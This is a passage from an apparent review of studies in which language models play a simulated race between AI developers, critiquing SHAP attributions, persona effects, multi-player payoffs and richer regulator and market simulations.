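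The researchers then calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the facts behind it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) explains the method for models built from decision trees. The method starts from the average prediction, adds the facts one at a time, and credits each fact with the change it makes. A fact's credit can depend on the order, so the method averages the credit over every possible order (120 for five facts). To get a fact's share, Pham and colleagues averaged the size of its credits over all decisions, ignoring their signs, and divided by the total for all five facts.

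| Population | Opponent's last action | Risk cap | Race position | Round | Own last action | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 12% | 14% | 20% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4% | 16% | 44% | 33% | 2% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 22% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 35% | 23% | 23% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7% | 40% | 13% | 24% | 16% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
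| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 17% | 27% | 9% | 14% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The last two columns show how well each forest predicted decisions that were not used to train it. AUC is the chance that the forest gives a randomly chosen Unsafe decision a higher score than a randomly chosen Safe one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of Unsafe decisions that the forest predicts correctly and the share of Safe decisions that it predicts correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect forest scores 1.

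For people, the opponent's last action has by far the largest share, at 48%. But the forest predicts human choices poorly, with an AUC of 0.62 and a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The shares add up to 100% however well the forest predicts, so the opponent's last action accounts for about half of the forest's small predictive power, not half of what people do.

Pham and colleagues say the result independently recovers the pattern in the human regression, but it comes from applying a different method to the same data, so it is not a replication. In the forest, as in the main regression, a pair's shared tendency to play Unsafe can look like a response to the opponent.

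Poor prediction doesn't prove that people chose at random. The human forest was trained on hundreds of people, who may have followed different rules. If half of them copied their opponent's last action and the other half did the opposite, that action would predict nothing on average. Each of the other forests was trained on a single language model, which probably makes prediction easier. A fairer comparison would be to train one forest on the choices of all seven models, without including the model's identity as an input.

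GPT-5-nano's results show why AUC should be read alongside a second measure. The forest fitted to its choices has an AUC of 0.82 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is no better than chance. GPT-5-nano plays Unsafe so rarely that the forest can predict Safe almost every time and usually be right, while missing nearly all the Unsafe choices.

Race position has the largest SHAP share for GPT-5-nano, at 44%, while the opponent's last action has only 4%. SHAP shares don't show direction, so the model could be playing Unsafe mainly when it is behind or mainly when it is ahead. Race position also has the largest share for GPT-5.4-nano, but that model's AUC of 0.56 is close to guessing, so its shares are weak evidence of what its choices respond to.

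The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are easier to interpret. The risk cap has the largest share for both models, and their forests predict well. Among the five OpenAI and Google models, these two also had the largest falls in Unsafe play as the cap rose, so both methods suggest that their choices respond to the cap.

The opponent's last action comes first for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, at 51% for Sonnet 5. Pham and colleagues say that Sonnet 5 is the only model to match the human ordering outright, but in their figures, only first place matches. A player's own last action comes last for people and second for Sonnet 5, and the rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.1. The opponent's last action also comes first for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 5.

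### What winning has to do with it

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points for people and about 20 across the models. This gap shows how lopsided the races were, but it is a poor guide to what players respond to, because the rules guarantee a gap in this direction. An outright winner must have made at least one more Unsafe choice than the loser, which is a gap of 11 points in a nine-round race. At the average length of the human races, 16 points is only about one and a half extra Unsafe choices.

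Another weakness of the pooled figure for models is that it mostly reflects models whose copies play differently from each other. Two copies that always make the same moves tie, so neither loses, and the most predictable models therefore contribute little to the 20-point gap.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that in races between people, winners' and losers' Unsafe rates rise and fall together, and more closely at higher caps. The rules don't require this. Players may be copying each other, but differences between pairs could also produce the pattern.

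### How a response to risk can look like copying

Claude Opus 5 plays Unsafe almost always at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also plays almost entirely Safe at the 60% cap, assuming equal numbers of races at each cap. The opponent's last action still has a 43% share in its forest, close to the human figure, and the forest predicts its choices perfectly. These figures therefore don't necessarily show that its choices depend heavily on its rival's.

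A simplified version of this policy shows where the 43% comes from. Suppose that the model looks only at the cap, choosing Unsafe at 10% and Safe at 60% and 90%. Because it plays against a copy of itself, every decision from round two on falls into one of these rows:

| Risk cap | Own last action | Opponent's last action | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
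| 90% | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Any one of the first three columns predicts the next choice perfectly. With equal numbers of decisions at each cap, the average chance of Unsafe is one-third. At the 10% cap, whichever of the three facts comes first raises the prediction from one-third to 1 and gets all the credit. Each fact comes first equally often, so each gets a third of the credit. The opponent's last action therefore gets 33%, even though the opponent's actions have no effect on the model's choices.

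The reported shares of 43% for the opponent's last action, 30% for the cap and 26% for the model's own last action are not far from this even split. Which of the three ranks first may depend on which facts the trees happened to use. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when two facts carry nearly the same information, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can reverse their ranking. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their work is a preprint by independent researchers, but the remedy is simply to train several forests and report how much the shares vary.

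Averaging over many forests would make the shares more stable, but they would still depend on which facts are included. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding a duplicate fact changes the credit given to all the others, even if the predictions stay the same. In the simplified example, leaving out the model's own last action would raise the opponent's share from a third to a half.

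Two other measures of importance also fail to show which fact the model used in this case. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes marginal importance, which is how much a fact helps by itself, from conditional importance, which is how much it adds once all the others are known. In the simplified example, the cap and the two last actions all have high marginal importance, because each predicts perfectly, but zero conditional importance, because none adds anything to the other two.

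Knowing how the race works settles the matter. The researchers fixed the cap before anyone moved, so the cap can affect the players' actions but not the other way around. Kumar and colleagues describe a version of the method that adds causes before their effects. In the example, this version would always add the cap first, giving it all the credit and the opponent's last action none. They see the need for such causal knowledge as a serious limitation, but the order of events in this race is certain.

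Sonnet 5's 51% share may also be partly misleading, although Pham and colleagues mark only Opus 5's that way. Like Opus 5, Sonnet 5 plays against itself and is very predictable, and 93% of its trajectories fall in the same two archetypes as Opus 5's. Its share could reflect copying, a response to the cap, or both.

A researcher could test whether a model responds to the opponent's last action by changing that action and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Suppose the model plays Safe in rounds three and four, while the opponent plays Unsafe then Safe in one version and Safe then Unsafe in the other. Each player starts round five with the same progress, earnings and accumulated risk in both versions. If the prompt shows only these totals and the last actions, any consistent difference in the model's next choice must be a response to the opponent's last action.

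### Is all-or-nothing play a mistake?

Opus 5's play is extreme, but at the high caps it earns more in self-play than a more moderate policy would. Mutual Unsafe play earns slightly more than mutual Safe play at the 10% cap (61.2 versus 59.0), but far less at 60% and 90%. If Opus 5 switches from Unsafe to Safe between 10% and 60%, each copy gets the better of the two outcomes at all three caps.

Moderate play can be much worse. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 54% of the time on average at the 90% cap, and a winner who plays at that rate has a 49% chance of losing everything. Two such players who matched each other's moves over nine rounds would each earn about 33 on average, compared with 59 from playing Safe. People averaged 56% at this cap, which is no better, and a model that copied their rate more closely would earn less.

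The evolutionary model also predicts a sudden switch from Unsafe to Safe, but at a cap just above 60%. Opus 5 apparently switches at a lower cap. This is better for both copies, but it departs from the equilibrium at 60%. There, a player facing a Conditionally Safe opponent can gain slightly by opening with Unsafe (61.6 against 59.0). Raising the cap to about 65% would remove that advantage, so choosing Safe at 60% is weak evidence that Opus 5 is irrational.

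Whether the policy would also work against a different opponent depends on how Opus 5 responds to an Unsafe move, which self-play cannot show. If it answers with an Unsafe move of its own, its Safe play at 90% fits the Conditionally Safe equilibrium. If it plays Safe regardless, a rival who opened with Unsafe and then copied Opus 5's moves would win every race, with an expected payoff of 97.5 compared with only 8.6 for Opus 5.

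Good results also don't prove that the model calculated its choices. Opus 5 might treat 10% as a low risk and the other two caps as high ones. This rule works well here because mutual Safe play becomes better than mutual Unsafe play at a cap of about 13%, which happens to lie between the lowest two caps.

Raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 would help separate these explanations. Two players who always choose Safe would then expect 509 each, and two who always choose Unsafe would expect about 466 each at the 10% cap. Safe would be better for both copies at all three caps. A model that was choosing the better outcome for itself and its copy should switch to Safe at 10%, while one that treated 10% as low would keep playing Unsafe.

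## Adding personas and more players

Pham and colleagues showed that a one-sentence persona telling a language model what kind of executive it is can move the model from almost always playing Safe to almost always playing Unsafe. They also ran races with three to five players, but those results are harder to interpret because adding a rival also changes the payoffs.

### Six levels of risk

Pham and colleagues designed three kinds of persona. The first has six levels of willingness to take risks, adapted from the six gambles the volunteers chose between. The second describes an executive who believes either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that one firm can gain only at another's expense. The third is a neutral sentence of matching length, which can show whether adding any sentence changes play. The paper gives results only for the six risk levels.

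Five of the seven main models played at all six levels, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model had 360 players per level, except Gemini 3 Flash, which had 330.

| Model | Rise in Unsafe rate from level 1 to level 6 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
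| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe less than 2% of the time at level 1 and more than 98% at level 6, a rise of 98.2 points. GPT-5.6 Terra's rise was almost the same, and the other five models' were smaller but still large. The rate of Unsafe play rose steadily with each level, except for a dip of less than a point at level 2 in the two nano models.

Models respond differently to the same level. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest Unsafe rate of the seven models at level 1 but came within 1.3 points of the highest at level 6. GPT-5-nano ranked fifth at level 1 and last at level 6. A researcher who wants a "moderately cautious" player therefore has to test how each model behaves at each level.

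Without a persona, Opus 5's play depended almost entirely on the risk cap. Its 81.6-point rise means that it played Unsafe at least 81.6% of the time on average at level 6. If its races were split evenly between the three caps, it averaged at least 72% Unsafe at the 60% and 90% caps, where it played almost entirely Safe without a persona. The persona can thus override a response to risk that had worked well for the model in self-play.

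Pham and colleagues also fitted regressions that control for the cap, but only for GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3 Flash. The persona's effect remained large in all three.

### Instructions and traits

Among people, the correlation between the gamble they chose and their Unsafe rate was −0.015. This result and the models' result come from different kinds of experiment, so comparing them doesn't show that attitudes to risk affect how models play but not how people play.

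The volunteers chose a gamble once, before the race, and nobody told them to play accordingly, so their choice measured an attitude to risk they already had. The researchers wrote the persona and put it in every prompt as an instruction. If it describes an executive who accepts large risks, and Unsafe carries a risk under the stated rules, the model only has to connect the two to choose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues therefore describe the persona as a strong behavioural instruction, not as evidence that the model has a stable risk preference.

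Even when a persona changes a model's behavior greatly, the reason can be unclear. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 gamble as people of different wealth, and the average risk scores differed by more than four standard deviations. The pattern fit both prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, and common stereotypes of rich and poor people. The data could not separate the two explanations.

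People and models could be compared like for like in two ways. Researchers could give people personas, telling half the volunteers to act as a cautious executive and half as a bold one, and measure how much their Unsafe rates differ. The rates would probably differ, as the model's do, since people can follow instructions. Alternatively, researchers could let the model choose a gamble without a persona, then test whether that choice predicts its play.

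*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) takes the second approach outside the race. It compares how stable people's and models' risk attitudes are across tasks in three domains, one of them a financial portfolio, and reports that some models are consistent. This consistency is closer to evidence of a trait than a response to a persona is, but it wouldn't show that the trait affects how a model races.

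An instruction can also change how often a model does something without making it respond to the stakes. In the six-player game with a shared fund, Huynh and colleagues told models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. Most then contributed less when their savings were not at risk, which was the better choice. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

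### Can a mixture of personas recreate human variety?

Most single models play in a narrow range of ways, and personas are an obvious remedy. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used them for this reason in a task where pairs search for rewards together. Without personas, the estimated risk preferences of Llama-3.3-70B agents varied less than people's (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.33), although the averages were fairly close (0.65 and 0.74).

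A mixture of players could easily match people's average Unsafe rate in the race. If 56% of the players were GPT-5.4-nano at level 6 and the rest were the same model at level 1, the overall rate would be about 56%, the same as people's over the first five rounds. Nearly every player would choose Unsafe either almost always or almost never, but adding players from the middle levels could fill in some of the range between. With suitable weights, the spread of Unsafe rates might look quite similar to people's.

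In the mixture, a player's risk persona would predict its Unsafe rate almost perfectly, but measured risk preference predicts almost nothing among people. A researcher who used the mixture to estimate the effect of adding more risk-tolerant people to the race would therefore find a large effect that the human data do not support.

Giving each model player a real participant's gamble choice would not solve this. In Fernández Domingos and Han's figures, the average choice on the scale from 1 to 6 was 2.85 in the 10% condition and 3.37 in the 90% condition. GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rate rises by about 21 points per level, so this difference alone would make it play Unsafe about 11 points more often at the 90% cap than at the 10% cap. The real participants played Unsafe about eight points less often at the 90% cap. This calculation is rough because the rise is not perfectly even, but it shows how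 a population built from accurate information about people could still behave unlike them.

Similar problems appear elsewhere. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites work in which 68% to 83% of effects that were absent in people were statistically significant in synthetic data. It also cites a large study of "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between individual twins and their originals was only about 0.2.

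More detailed personas may not help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), adding attributes to personas brought the model's internal representations of different personas closer together. Simple personas also predicted people's responses to advertisements, emails and social media posts better than detailed ones did. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) built 50 personas from the sex, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants in a coordination experiment. These personas made the models behave more like people, but the main differences remained.

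Personas work better when they describe something that matters in the game. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) used 21 measures from behavioural economics in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. The models' choices became more like people's, mostly for the player responding to the offer.

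The most encouraging result comes from *General Social Agents* (2025), which prompted agents to reason at different strategic depths and chose the mix of agents that best fitted human play in one game. That mix predicted people's choices in new games far better than the model without these prompts.

This suggests building personas for the race around how a player responds to its rival, since the opponent's last action is the most consistent predictor of human play. One persona might match an Unsafe move immediately, while another might ignore it. The cooperative and adversarial personas fit this better than the risk levels do, because they concern beliefs about rivals. Even a good mixture of personas could miss how one person's play changes during a race, so researchers would need to check each player's moves throughout the race, along with the opponents that player met.

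### What extra players do to the payoffs

With more than two players, no table of one player's action against another's can give the stage payoffs. Pham and colleagues use a rule from Han and colleagues that depends only on how many players choose each action. If k of N players choose Safe, the payoffs in that round are:

Safe payoff = 4 ÷ (k + 1.5 × (N − k)) − 1

Unsafe payoff = 1.5 × 4 ÷ (k + 1.5 × (N − k))

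The 4 is the market that all players share in each round, the 1.5 is the speed of an Unsafe player, and the 1 is the cost of precautions. One figure caption in the paper mistakenly omits the factor of 1.5 from the Unsafe payoff. Without it, an Unsafe player facing one Safe player would earn 1.6 instead of 2.4.

| Players | All play Safe | Only one plays Unsafe: that player | Only one plays Unsafe: each Safe player | All play Unsafe |
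|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.33 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.09 | −0.27 | 0.80 |

The market stays the same size however many players share it, but each Safe player still pays the full cost of precautions. If everyone plays Safe in a market of 4, four players earn nothing in a round and five lose money. Han and colleagues showed that when the prize is too small to matter, universal safety can be the better outcome only if the market is worth more than the number of players times the cost of precautions. A market of 4 does not meet this condition with four or five players, but the market of 6 used in some of their five-player calculations does.

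The immediate temptation to play Unsafe hardly changes. Switching from Safe to Unsafe while everyone else plays Safe adds 1.40 with two players and 1.29 with five. The prize matters much more, because a tie now splits it more ways:

| Players | Everyone always plays Safe | One Unsafe move while the others always play Safe, 90% cap | Cap above which all-Safe beats all-Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.0 | 99.4 | 13% |
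| 3 | 36.3 | 93.9 | 20% |
| 4 | 25.0 | 91.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 18.2 | 89.5 | 33% |

The two middle columns give one player's expected earnings over nine rounds. Even at the highest cap, breaking a tie with one Unsafe move gains about 40 points with two players and 71 with five. The last column is based on comparing earnings when everyone always plays Safe, 136/N − 9, with earnings when everyone always plays Unsafe, 136/N × (1 − cap). The two are equal when the cap is 9N/136.

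Adding players therefore makes breaking away more tempting and universal safety less valuable. At caps of 60% and 90%, the group would still do better if everyone always played Safe.

Theory predicts more Unsafe play in larger groups for another reason as well. The more players there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them plays Unsafe and wins. In races dominated by the prize, Han and colleagues find that imitation favours safety over Always Unsafe only above this level of risk:

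1 − 1 ÷ (1.5 × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

That is 78% for two players, 88% for three, 92% for four and 94% for five. The formula comes from the earlier model, so it does not give exact predictions for the newer race. Copying also becomes ambiguous when rivals choose different actions. Han and colleagues' conditional players return to Safe only if everyone has just played Safe, so one Unsafe player can lead all the others to play Unsafe.

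### The 180 races

Pham and colleagues ran these races with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, without personas. In each race, every player was a copy of the same model. Each model played ten races for every combination of group size and risk cap, making 180 races and 6,120 decisions in total.

| Players in the race | Unsafe rate, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe rate, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
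| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model's Unsafe rate rises steadily with group size. GPT-5-nano's rate rises by about two-thirds between three and four players (the paper says it "roughly doubles") and then falls. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changes. As with two players, neither model clearly responds to the risk cap at any of the three sizes.

The published confidence intervals make the differences look more certain than they are. For GPT-5-nano with four players at the 60% cap, the rate is 30.3%, with an interval of 25.7% to 35.4%. That interval treats 340 decisions as independent, although they come from only ten races. If decisions in the same race had a correlation of just 0.1, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 20% to 40%.

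The largest apparent change is between the two-player races and these larger races. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55% of the time on average with one rival, and at least 84% (rounded) with two or more. The extra rivals may have caused the rise, but the larger races also had a longer prompt and different payoffs, came from mixed sources, and had no matched two-player condition.

A better test would use the same prompt format for all four group sizes and adjust the payoffs for the number of players. If the market were worth 2 per player, everyone would earn 1 in an all-Safe round and 2 in an all-Unsafe round, whatever the group size. Keeping the prize at 100 would shrink each player's share of a tie as the group grows, while raising it to preserve that share would make winning outright more valuable. Running both versions would show how much this choice affects the results.

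### Leaders and trailers

With several rivals, one number can no longer describe a player's position, so Pham and colleagues sort players into three groups before each decision. A leader has the most progress, alone or tied. A trailer is alone in last place, and everyone else is in the middle. The table gives Unsafe rates for each position, with the six persona levels combined into pairs. An asterisk marks rates based on fewer than 20 decisions.

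| Persona | GPT-5-nano: leader | Middle | Trailer | GPT-5.4-nano: leader | Middle | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Levels 1–2 | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.0%* |
| Levels 3–4 | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 95.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Levels 5–6 | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 99.3% | 100.0%* | 100.0%* |

GPT-5.4-nano's choices depend almost entirely on its persona, and whether it is leading or trailing makes little difference. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano plays Unsafe more often when trailing than when leading, as it would if falling behind made it take more risks. With high-risk personas, it plays Unsafe more often when leading.

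Pham and colleagues explain the reversal as a selection effect. Unsafe moves add more progress, so players who tend to play Unsafe become leaders. Their Unsafe rate was already high before they took the lead. This is a better explanation than a change in how the model reacts to being ahead.

A small example shows how strong this can be. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, regardless of position. After one round, the first player is ahead with a probability of 48% and the second with a probability of 8%; otherwise they are level. Players who are ahead then have a 74% chance of choosing Unsafe in the next round, compared with 46% for those who are behind, even though being ahead has no effect on either player's choices.

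This requires a lasting difference between players, even though they are all copies of the same model. A tendency to repeat the last action would be enough to create one, and so would giving players in the same race different persona levels. Purely random differences from round to round would not produce the gap.

The way the groups are defined could also produce both halves of the pattern. When all players are level, they all count as leaders, so races in which everyone plays alike add many leaders and hardly any trailers. Suppose everyone always plays Safe in half the races and chooses at random in the other half. The trailers all come from the random races and play Unsafe 50% of the time, but the all-Safe races pull the leaders' average below 50%. If those races were all-Unsafe instead, the leaders' average would be above 50%.

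GPT-5-nano without a persona fits the first case fairly well. The position figures cover 2,700 of its 3,060 decisions, exactly the number left after removing the 360 opening moves. Comparing the Unsafe totals with and without those moves suggests it opened with Unsafe only about 2% of the time, so most of its races must have started with everyone level and playing Safe. Trailing players may have chosen Unsafe more often because they were reacting to falling behind, or only because players tend to fall behind in races with more Unsafe play.

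The middle group also includes players tied behind a single leader, because none of them is strictly last. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano made 1,065 decisions in the middle group and only 175 as a trailer. Combining the two groups gives an Unsafe rate of about 31% for players who are behind, compared with 19.7% for those who are ahead or level.

### Separating position from past play

To test whether position itself matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the player's earlier behavior the same. Pham and colleagues suggest accounting for players' earlier actions or assigning those actions at random. They tested cover stories with fixed-state replay, in which a player makes a single move from a saved position, and this method already provides most of what the new test requires.

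Two versions of the saved position could differ only in what the rivals had done. Suppose a model in a three-player race has played Unsafe twice in five rounds, giving it 6.0 steps of progress. In the first version, each rival has played Unsafe once and has 5.5 steps. In the second, each has played it three times and has 6.5. The model's own actions and setback risk are the same in both versions, and the rivals' last actions can be the same too. The model's earnings would differ by less than one point. If the model played Unsafe more often in the second version, its own past behaviour could not be the reason.

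A replay covers only one decision, so a second experiment could follow whole races. Before round one, the program would give a randomly chosen player a head start of half a step. Chance would then decide who led at first, so players with the head start would, on average, have been no more inclined to play Unsafe beforehand than the others. Researchers should compare players by head start, not by later position, because later positions again depend on how they played.

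Both experiments should combine every persona level with every risk cap. The published position figures pool the three caps, so they cannot show whether a persona changes the model's response to position or whether that response also depends on the cap. The head-start experiment would also work with volunteers. The evidence that falling behind leads them to play Unsafe likewise comes from positions they had created themselves.

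## Building richer simulations of AI competition

The two-action race has no regulator, customers or investors, so it cannot show how inspections, public distrust or a loss of funding would change a company's choices. Researchers have built simulations that add these, with language models making many of the decisions. These simulations let researchers study more questions, but they make it harder to work out what good play is and to find people who have played the same game.

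### A developer, a regulator and a user

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a game with three roles. The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. The same model plays all three roles, and the players cannot communicate. Fernández Domingos and Han, who worked on this study, also ran the race experiment with people.

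If the user adopts a safe system, each player gains 4 before costs. Complying costs the developer 0.5, and strict enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 in one condition and 5 in another. A developer caught breaking the rules loses 1.5. The regulator pays 0.5 to punish it and receives a reward, which the researchers varied. An unsafe system is worth 0.8 or −0.4 to the user, depending on how harmful it is.

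The researchers also varied what trust means. With full trust, a trusting user adopts the system whatever the regulator does. With conditional trust, the user adopts it only if the regulator has a reputation for being strict. In both versions, the user can refuse to trust at all. The table gives the payoffs to the user, developer and regulator, in that order, when enforcement is cheap:

| Developer and regulator | Full trust | Conditional trust | No trust |
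|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, strict | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Complies, lenient | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Defects, strict | 0.8 or −0.4, 2.5, 3 + reward | 0.8 or −0.4, 2.5, 3 + reward | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Defects, lenient | 0.8 or −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When users fully trust the developer, a developer facing a lenient regulator earns 4 by defecting and 3.5 by complying. The regulator gains from punishing a defecting developer only if the reward for doing so is above 1, or above 5.5 when enforcement is expensive. Even then, once the developer complies, the regulator does better by being lenient, which would tempt the developer to defect again. In the evolutionary version of this game, the usual result is that users trust, developers defect and regulators are lenient.

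Conditional trust gives the regulator a reason to be strict, because a lenient regulator loses its users. When enforcement is cheap, a strict regulator earns 3.5 if the developer complies, while a lenient one earns nothing. When enforcement is expensive, a strict regulator earns −1, so the regulator does better being lenient, even though it loses its users.

### Two models, opposite reactions

In games of a single round, the two models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways:

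| Trust and cost of enforcement | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust, cheap | Users mostly refuse to trust, developers vary, regulators are often strict | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Full trust, expensive | Users mostly refuse to trust, developers vary, regulators are often strict | Users trust, developers comply, regulators are strict |
| Conditional trust, cheap | More trust, compliance and strictness | Users refuse to trust, developers defect, regulators are lenient |
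| Conditional trust, expensive | More trust, compliance and strictness | Users refuse to trust, developers defect, regulators are lenient |

Under conditional trust, GPT-4o matches the game-theoretic prediction when enforcement is cheap, and Mistral Large matches it when enforcement is expensive. When enforcement is cheap, Mistral Large departs from the prediction, and its usual outcome gives every player 0, although trust and compliance would have given them 4, 3.5 and 3.5. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the players may be stuck in that outcome rather than making an obvious mistake.

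Mistral Large's choice of a strict regulator under full trust is harder to justify. When enforcement greatly reduces the regulator's payoff and the developer complies, a strict regulator earns −1, while a lenient one would earn 4. GPT-4o's regulators also tended to become stricter as the reward for catching a developer rose, even though they could receive that reward only when users trusted, and users mostly didn't.

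Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust may damage the "social pact" because developers and regulators tend to defect more under conditional trust than under full trust. In single-round games, Mistral Large's results support this, but GPT-4o's show the reverse. The finding therefore depends on which of these two models, both available by early 2025, is playing, so it would be risky to base advice to a real regulator on it.

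Playing ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators mostly cooperated at first but did so less as the game went on, while its users' trust stayed low. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. According to the paper's results section, Mistral Large was mostly trusting and compliant in these longer games even with conditional trust, but according to its discussion section, users would not trust under that condition.

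The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in single-round games with conditional trust and low enforcement costs. In most cases, distrust, defection and leniency became the main outcome for both models. This reversed GPT-4o's usual play, so a short description of one player could matter more than the payoffs.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with what they have learned about real users, companies and regulators. Researchers could test this by calling the roles A, B and C and keeping the payoffs the same. If the models' choices changed, the role names must have been affecting them.

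This game adds a regulator and a user to the race setting, but it has only one developer, so there is no race. The developer can save 0.5 by defecting, but it has no rival to beat to a prize. The study lists competition between developers as future work.

### A market with six AI companies

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, do include competing developers. Their simulation has six AI companies, four types of funder, a regulator, a news outlet, an organisation that publishes test scores, and 51 groups of consumers. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models make some of the decisions, and fixed code handles the rest:

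| Part of the simulation | What the language model decides | What the code decides |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Whether to spend a larger or smaller share on research, safety and product, and which tests to prioritise | How spending changes a system's abilities |
| Funders | How much money each company gets | How much money is available |
| Regulator | Whether to intervene, how, and against whom | What each intervention does |
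| Consumers | Nothing | Which company they use and how satisfied they are |
| News coverage and accidents | Nothing | What the news covers, and when accidents happen and how serious they are |

For each of the three kinds of spending, a company's model chooses from a five-point scale running from "much less" to "much more". That gives it 125 possible answers a month, compared with two for a player in the race, even before counting its priorities among up to 13 tests.

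The trade-off between speed and safety remains, but it is now a matter of degree. Each company starts with a 20% chance of an accident per month, which the code multiplies by (1 − 1.5 × the share of the company's budget spent on safety). Raising that share from 10% to 40% cuts the risk by about half, before adjustments for past accidents, but the money has to come from research or product.

As in the race, success brings more risk. The code also multiplies the chance of an accident by (0.3 + 1.5 × market share), so a company with 60% of the market faces more than two and a half times the risk of one with 10%. But the smaller company can have an accident too, whereas a player who loses the race never suffers a setback. A company that has an accident loses customers, but not all its earnings, as a player does after a setback in the race. In one run, a critical accident cut the leading company's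 market share by 36 percentage points in a month, and its share later recovered to about 68%.

### How much the language models contribute

Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to advertise their systems. They asked whether keeping a benchmark's questions and scoring weights private would bring its scores closer to consumer satisfaction. When language models made the decisions, privacy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other 3.

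Clinical Reasoning, one of the three, shows how secrecy can backfire. The public version puts 65% of its weight on knowledge. Companies in the simulation are better at reasoning than knowledge, because the benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more. The private version moves some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rise even though the systems are no more useful to doctors.

This result depends very little on the language models. When the researchers reran the simulation with simple rules making all the decisions, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. In those runs, the change in scoring weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect. The companies' spending mattered earlier, by making them better at some skills than others, but simple rules were enough to produce that pattern.

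The agreement makes the finding about benchmarks more credible, because it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. It also means that the finding says almost nothing about how language models compete. For that, their spending decisions are more informative. The researchers ran 15 matched simulations with each of three models:

| Model | Average share spent on safety | Planning notes that mention accidents or related harms |
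|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26–30% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20–24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26–32% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 wrote about accidents a third as often as Sonnet 4.6 but spent about as much on safety, so the models' written reasoning is a poor guide to their spending. The differences in spending are tentative because each model had only three runs in each of five conditions. Dave and colleagues note that the simulation has too many players, benchmarks and rounds to solve exactly. Without an equilibrium for comparison, nobody can say whether spending 20% or 30% on safety is better.

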